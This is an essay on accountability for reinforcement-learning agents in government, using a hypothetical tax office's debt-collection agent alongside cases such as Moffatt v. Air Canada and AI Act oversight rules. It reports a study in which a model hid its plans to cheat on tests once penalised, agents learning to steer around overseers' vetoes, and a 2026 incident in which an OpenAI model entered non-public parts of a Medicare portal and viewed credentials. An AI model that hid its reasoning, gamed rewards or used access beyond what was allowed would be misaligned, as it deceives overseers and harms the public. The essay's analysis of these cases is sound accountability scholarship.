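Rewarding good explanations could make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that wrote out its plans to cheat on programming tests. When they penalised it for this, it learned to hide the plans and went on cheating. If a tax office trained its agent to write reasons that reviewers approve of, those reasons would become another proxy, and the agent could learn to write what reviewers like while choosing levies on other grounds.

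In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become less *monitorable*, meaning less useful to people or programs trying to detect what the model was doing. An office therefore cannot assume that a check on last year's model holds for its replacement. Giving a debtor a reason also requires more than monitoring does. Reasoning that contains a warning sign may be good enough for a monitor even if most of it is irrelevant, but the reason in the debtor's letter must be one that affected the decision.

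The office can treat the agent's written reasons as possible explanations and test them. Suppose the agent writes that it chose a levy because the debtor has not been in touch since March. The office can run the same file 100 times, then add a telephone call in April and run it another 100 times. If the agent levies in 90 of the first runs and 88 of the second, the lack of contact probably had little effect on the decision. If the number drops to 15, the call mattered, and the office has found a counterfactual that it can give the debtor. The office should also test facts that are missing from the reasons, such as the debtor's name or postcode, in the same way.

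A fact can matter without passing this test. If a large debt and a missing telephone call would each have been enough for a levy, changing only one of them makes no difference, so the office also has to try changing some facts together. For important decisions, a few hundred extra runs would be a small burden compared with a wrongful levy.

### Officials who rationalise

It may seem unfair to demand reasons from software, because people are often wrong about their own. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019)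 argues that demanding a full account of an algorithm's inner workings holds it to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet.

This is a good argument against requiring a complete account of every weight in a network, which the CJEU does not require either. It is a weaker argument for accepting whatever reason an agent produces, because organisations don't rely on a collector's self-knowledge alone. Her supervisor can ask why she imposed a levy on this debtor and not the one in the next file, check the records for the three ignored letters she gives as her reason, and overrule her.

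A language model can answer questions too, but its answer is new text, which may have as little to do with the original choice as the first explanation did. However, if the office has kept the file and the version of the agent that handled it, it can rerun that frozen agent with one fact changed, as often as it likes. It can't repeat a decision this way with a human collector, who would remember the first time.

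The reply from precedent is stronger. When an office tells a man that it levied him because he has a steady job, other debtors can hold it to that reason. A woman without a job can ask why the office levied her as well. The office must then change its decision, identify a relevant difference or admit that its earlier reason was incomplete. Human collectors are often inconsistent, but because they have given reasons, others can see the inconsistency and a court has something to enforce.

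Ordinary reinforcement learning does not bind an agent to the reasons the office has already given. The agent chooses based on its current estimates, and retraining can change those without anyone noticing that last year's letters no longer describe the policy. The office therefore has to turn its reasons into rules and test each new version of the policy against them. In the example with a limit of 0.3 levies per account, it could levy only late debtors who have a steady job. That would cost 0.9 per account, but the office could then tell every late debtor which fact decided the case.

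## Who answers for what the agent does

A debtor who gets a bad reason for a levy will want to know who answers for it. Perhaps nobody at the tax office chose the levy, and the staff may reply that the agent learned to impose it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that with a learning machine this can be a valid excuse for everybody involved.

### The responsibility gap

His argument has three steps.

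1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns in use cannot predict what it will do in a given situation, so they lack this control.
3. Nobody else had control either, so it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine states what the machine will do, and so passes control, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so no manual can describe the rules it will follow. Matthias imagines a lift that uses reinforcement learning to reduce waiting times in an office tower.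 It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it has to make mistakes in order to work, so they are not merely a flaw in the product.

Society already accepts some accidents for which nobody is to blame. For example, if a technician steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a long signal delay, everybody shares the loss. Matthias expects such cases to become more common, widening the gap in responsibility, because he thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines.

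### What people still choose

The first step asks too much if it means that people must foresee each particular outcome. An office that lets its agent act at random on 5 per cent of 200,000 early accounts knows in advance that about 5,000 people will face a levy only so that the agent can learn, though it doesn't know which people. The manager who approved the experiment can hardly claim that a complaint from one of them was unforeseeable. Courts in negligence cases also tend to ask whether somebody could have foreseen that kind of harm, rather than the particular victim or date.

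The second step is right that nobody picks the agent's individual actions. But people make at least five choices that shape all of them.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What they could have found out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Managers and a programmer | A reward for closing accounts, with any discounting, makes the agent levy everybody at first notice |
| Discount factor | An engineer | Below 0.55, an agent rewarded in money also levies first |
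| Permitted actions | Managers and lawyers | An agent that may not levy early accounts will never do so |
| Data | A programmer and the staff who keep the files | Unrecorded telephone calls make reminders look better than they are |
| Release | The head of the office | Roughly how many exploratory levies a year to expect |

The lift's manufacturer could also have added a rule that overrides the learned policy and sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. For an accountable organisation it is the main point, because an ombudsman can ask why the office released the agent even if nobody can explain its behaviour on a particular afternoon.

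His claim that reinforcement learning removes the line between training and use also holds only for agents that keep learning while in use. An office that freezes its agent's policy uses the same policy it tested. A neural network can still respond unexpectedly to a file unlike any in the tests, so freezing reduces unpredictability but does not eliminate it.

These objections don't rule out two kinds of case. In one, something happens that nobody had reason to expect, even after careful work. For example, banks' agents might respond to the tax office's agent by seizing money sooner.

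It can also be unclear who should answer when different people make different choices about the agent. Suppose a manager asks for a reward of 1 per closed account, and an engineer leaves the discount factor at the usual 0.9. Together, these choices make the agent levy everybody at once. Without discounting, it would have no reason to prefer levies, and if the reward were in money instead, it would send reminders first. Each person can therefore truthfully say that their own choice would have been harmless without the other's. Whoever had the job of checking the combination should answer for the result. If nobody had that job, the head of the office should answer for not assigning it.

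### One gap or several

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that people can extend to new kinds of technology. People can respond to a wrong by demanding an answer, objecting or imposing a penalty, among other ways, and not all of these require one culprit who foresaw everything. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and adds that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

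Flexibility helps only if somebody actually responds. A debtor can be angry with the agent, and the office can retrain it, but neither gets her wages back. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the dispute has gone wrong because people use one word for several things. They distinguish four gaps:

| What may be missing | Meaning | At the tax office |
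|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The manager and the engineer each have a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A collector cannot tell a colleague why she confirmed a levy |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explain their actions to a public forum | Only the supplier's data analysts understand the policy, and no committee can easily question them |
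| Active responsibility | People see their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to act on it | The engineers watch revenue and think of levies as somebody else's concern |

On this account, Matthias described only the gap in culpability, which existed before learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies have always spread decisions over so many people that no one seems to be at fault, which political theorists call the *problem of many hands*. Machine learning adds new participants and makes the process harder to follow.

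Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still take the gap in culpability seriously. People who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. They also warn against expecting one remedy to solve every problem. Software that explains its choices does not make anyone willing to listen to a complaint, and a new liability law may compensate victims without changing how engineers work. They propose "meaningful human control", under which designers align the whole system of people and machines with the relevant human reasons and abilities. This is only a sketch, so an office would still have to work out what such control requires for a levy.

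The division is useful because the gaps need different fixes. The tax office could close the third gap by requiring in its contract that the supplier's analysts appear before a committee. That would not help with the fourth, which depends on what engineers are told to care about and how managers judge their work.

### Blame and liability

A court can often make an organisation pay without finding a person to blame. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

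In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

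Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need this information to decide the case. The tribunal also did not ask which employee had made the mistake. The same reasoning would fit a tax office whose agent tells a debtor she has 90 days to appeal when the law gives her 30.

The decision does not bind other courts, though, and it rests on negligence, so an organisation that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Wrongly seized wages are an easier case, because in most legal systems the office would have to return money it had no right to take, however careful it had been.

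A supplier's position is less certain. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, ask who would be liable if a fish stock collapsed after an agency followed quotas set by a learning agent. A negligence claim would have to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. The developer could reply that the agent's policy depended on what the agent encountered after the developer handed it over. If a court accepted this, the developer would escape liability for much the same reason that Matthias gives for excusing everybody from blame. A record of what the developer knew at each stage would weaken this defence.

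### A person to oversee the agent

Lawmakers' usual remedy is to put a person between the agent and its effects. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
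- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give the job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties start in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules, for the uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tax office would adopt the standard by choice.

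Ben Green doubts that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared the duties they give overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform those duties. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants used an algorithm's risk scores to make predictions about criminal defendants. They could not judge how accurate the scores were, and their predictions were worse than the scores alone. Green also argues that promising oversight does harm because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

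People sometimes oversee well. The American critical care doctors who saw a sepsis model's advice often corrected it when it was poor, and they chose better treatments than the model did. But they were experts with only six written cases to consider. A collector might have 100 proposed levies to check each day. If one in 1,000 is wrongful, she will see one about every two weeks, and she could approve every file unread and be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

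People may also lack the time to check every action. New York State's debt-collection system triggered more than 30,000 automated actions a week. At three minutes each, checking them would take 1,500 hours a week, or about 40 full-time staff. Matthias makes a similar point about a machine that diagnoses cancer where no pathologist is available, arguing that if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the machine. The office can reduce the work by checking only levies, not reminders, but it should calculate the hours this would take before it promises that a person reviews each one.

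An overseer who cannot really control the system may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her cases include the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot handed control back to the pilots in a confusing emergency and public accounts blamed pilot error.

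A 2018 crash in Arizona fits the pattern. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Uber had disabled the car maker's own emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been careless, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had also assigned one person to monitor a system that rarely required her to intervene, a job people are known to do badly.

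A collector at the tax office who clicks "approve" on 100 levies a day would have her name in the file, but the people who set her daily target would not. One fair test of responsibility is whether she could have refused a levy. If she had neither the time nor the information to refuse, the person who arranged her work should answer for it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review. The tax office could produce some of that evidence cheaply by testing its collectors on files with known errors.

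### Judging one step of a long sequence

Overseeing a reinforcement learning agent is harder than overseeing a scoring system, because a single action may make sense only in light of what follows. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, professional commentators thought its 37th move was a mistake. A human supervisor with a veto would probably have blocked the move, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

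In the tax example, a collector who looked only at the next payment might overrule a reminder, because part of its value comes from a levy that the office has not imposed yet. She could also make the opposite error and approve letters that she should stop. One letter to a debtor is harmless, but a letter every week for half a year may be harassment, and she will not notice if she sees only this week's letter.

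When she reviews a single step, she can check whether the file is about the right person, whether the law allows this action now, and whether it would do serious harm even if everything else went to plan. She cannot tell much about its timing without knowing the intended course of action, such as "remind now, levy in a month if unpaid, and expect half of debtors to reach that stage". A second reviewer could read a sample of closed accounts from beginning to end, which is the only way to see the 26 letters together.

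The overseer's vetoes also become part of the agent's environment. Suppose collectors review only late levies and write off the debt whenever they refuse one. Each refusal may be right, but the agent can still learn from them, as it would from a rise in appeals, that late levies often bring in nothing. It may then start to levy people at first notice, when no collector is checking.

Whether this happens depends on the records and the learning method. If the log lists a refused levy as a levy that failed, the agent will learn to avoid the stage with the overseer. If the log lists it as a write-off, Q-learning will keep sending reminders because it values late accounts by their best action. Sarsa values them by the action actually taken, so it will still adapt to the refusals. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that, under certain conditions,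 interruptions do not distort what Q-learning or a modified Sarsa eventually learns. However, the agent's forecasts will be too high if it ignores refusals. If collectors refuse half of late levies, it will keep valuing a reminder at 67 when it is worth 58.

### Reward Reports

An overseer at the end of the process cannot undo the choices made at the start. In their white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, Gilbert and colleagues identify four design choices and a typical risk of each.

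- *Horizon.* The designer decides how far ahead the agent plans. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may brake violently at every stop sign. With too long a horizon, it may crawl along to save fuel for a junction miles away. A longer horizon also needs more information, which may then pass between parties who should not share it. A tax agent that planned years ahead would do better with data from employers and banks.
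- *Rewards.* The risk is reward hacking.
- *Information.* The designer decides which states and actions to include. The white paper calls the risk "regulatory capture", because a firm that defines the problem may end up controlling something that belongs to the public. Its example is a self-driving car company that manages traffic for a whole city.
- *Multiple agents.* Several parties respond to the same system, and a measure may stop being a good guide once they do. The white paper points to the blackout in South Australia in 2016, when bad weather combined with market participants who did not behave as the designers of the system had assumed. That grid did not run on reinforcement learning, but a learning agent would depend on similar assumptions.

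Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a document with six sections. For the tax office, it might look like this:

| Section | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | The collections department, with a named official |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures inside the reward, those kept outside it, and known failures | Money minus costs is rewarded; levies and successful appeals are only monitored |
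| Institutional interface | Agencies and people affected, explanations, and ways to contest a decision | Debtors, employers and banks; how to appeal |
| Implementation | Details of the reward, algorithm and data, with their limits | Discount factor 0.9 and monthly steps; telephone calls are missing from the files |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far to trust them | An estimate of 67 per account from old files, then a trial |
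| System maintenance | Dates for review, events that trigger an extra one, and a log of changes | Every three months, or at once if successful appeals double |

Unlike older documents such as *model cards*, which describe a trained model at one moment, a Reward Report includes a log of changes. Designers update the report on a fixed schedule and whenever a trigger occurs, recording what changed, why, and which of their earlier assumptions were wrong.

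The most detailed example is a made-up deployment of a real research system, Project Flow, at a motorway exit near Oakland in California. A central agent recommends speeds and lanes to self-driving cars so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Its reward is

> r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h, 0)

Here v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second and h is the gap in seconds between a connected car and the vehicle in front. The sum runs over all the connected cars. The agent therefore does best when traffic moves at 25 metres a second and no connected car follows too closely. The log then tells a small story about Caltrans, the state transport department, which runs the system:

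| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2020 | First report, based only on simulation |
| 1 January 2021 | Trial begins on the road; Caltrans will meet officials from Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks |
| 14 February | Results are worse than in simulation; the simulated stretch of road grows from 500 to 800 metres |
| 1 April | The agent is holding back diesel vehicles; officials begin to measure this but leave the reward alone, since accidents and drivers' complaints have not risen |
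| 15 May | Diesel traffic at the exit has fallen markedly; no change |
| 12 June | Residents of neighbouring Emeryville complain of noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets; an emergency meeting sets up a taskforce |

The reward has no term for streets beyond the exit, so the agent's reward did not fall when lorries moved there. The log let officials trace the problem quickly. In court, Caltrans could not call the diverted traffic unforeseeable, because it had logged the cause ten weeks earlier. The white paper describes Reward Reports as "design receipts" for this reason, and says they are likely to help people who bring claims for harm.

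But nobody acted on 1 April, despite the log. Only Oakland and Berkeley had a formal right to contest the system, and the people who suffered lived in Emeryville. One of the two remedies under discussion is a city ordinance to keep diesel vehicles off residential streets, which would change the law to suit the agent. The report is also inconsistent about when officials first noticed the diesel problem. Its list of known failures cites the February entry, while the log puts it in April. An organisation would need somebody to check the report after it is written.

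The other examples do not show an organisation governing a learning system this way either. One covers MuZero, a game-playing program. Another uses a published account to reconstruct the history of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that began in 1997. The third covers BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, and was prepared with help from the chatbot's designers. It usefully shows that, as of January 2023, Meta had not said how often it would retrain the chatbot or what would prompt it to. Gilbert and colleagues invite outsiders to contribute reports to a public collection, but their paper offers no evidence that a report has changed what an organisation did.

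### Who gains power

A Reward Report lists the people affected, but it does not say who should fill in the blanks. Chapman and colleagues examine what happens to power when an agency adopts a reinforcement learner. They adapt a scheme by the political theorist Steven Lukes, which has three levels:

- *Decision-making power* is the ability to make others comply. Whoever defines the reward can put one group's interests ahead of another's.
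- *Agenda-setting power* is control over the options. It lies with whoever decides what kinds of reward and environment the agency can consider.
- *World-making power* is the ability to shape what people take for granted. Whoever defines the states and actions decides what the problem appears to be.

In the fishery example, the agent sets a yearly quota, the state is the number of fish, and the reward is the harvest. A different designer could include the rest of the ecosystem in the state, or let the agent temporarily close particular waters instead of setting a quota. Each version would produce a different policy, and fishing crews who dislike the quota might never learn that someone had ruled out closures before training began.

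Officials have always had some of this power, and any statistical model leaves things out, but Chapman and colleagues see two differences with reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner recommends an action, whereas a forecast leaves the agency to work out what to do. A learned policy is also harder to question than a simpler model, so more depends on the people who defined the problem.

Those people increasingly work for technology companies. If the agency relies on a company's platform, the company can influence which options appear, even though elected politicians keep the final say. Chapman and colleagues give carbon taxes and subsidies as a case where a supplier might have a financial interest in which options are offered. A tax office could have the same problem if its supplier charged a fee for each automated action, because the supplier would have little reason to include "write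 off" among the options.

Much of this is a warning rather than a finding, because agencies had proposed such systems for environmental work far more often than they had used them. The paper recommends consulting affected communities when defining the problem, keeping data and algorithms open, and asking lawyers to settle in advance who is responsible. Open code is less useful to an agency that cannot afford the computing to retrain the agent, so the paper also calls for records of the training.

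### An agent in the Medicare portal

In 2026 a parliament had to deal with an AI agent's action that nobody had ordered. An unreleased OpenAI model was working in an internal training and evaluation environment. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, without permission. There it ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached medical records or data on individual patients.

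The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal |
| August | OpenAI finds out, while reviewing training incidents after its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the government by writing to a publicly listed email address |
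| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email. Kwon told the inquiry that staff had wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the email went to the address it did because people at the company had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts instead of ministers.

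The hearing had most of the elements in Bovens's definition of accountability. OpenAI had to explain itself to a committee that could question it, and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, passed judgement by calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". The committee obtained an apology and several commitments. OpenAI will notify affected parties at once, even if its information is incomplete. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, now monitors models in training in real time, and says it would support a legal duty to report such breaches. The monitoring has had some effect, since the company told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

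Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting compulsory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend the inquiry.

The committee still had people to question, even though the model was unpredictable. Nobody at OpenAI had told it to enter the portal, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen that a question about skin medicines would lead there. But people had chosen to train the model with a route to the internet, and had decided how closely to watch it and when to tell the Australians. Kwon answered for the company on the last two decisions. The committee did not need to settle whether any one engineer deserved blame.

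The hearing's weakness was that it depended on the company for the facts. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, so a less forthcoming company might never have faced a hearing. A legal duty to report would help, and could have shortened the delay between August and 10 September, but not the weeks before August, when OpenAI did not know what its model had done.
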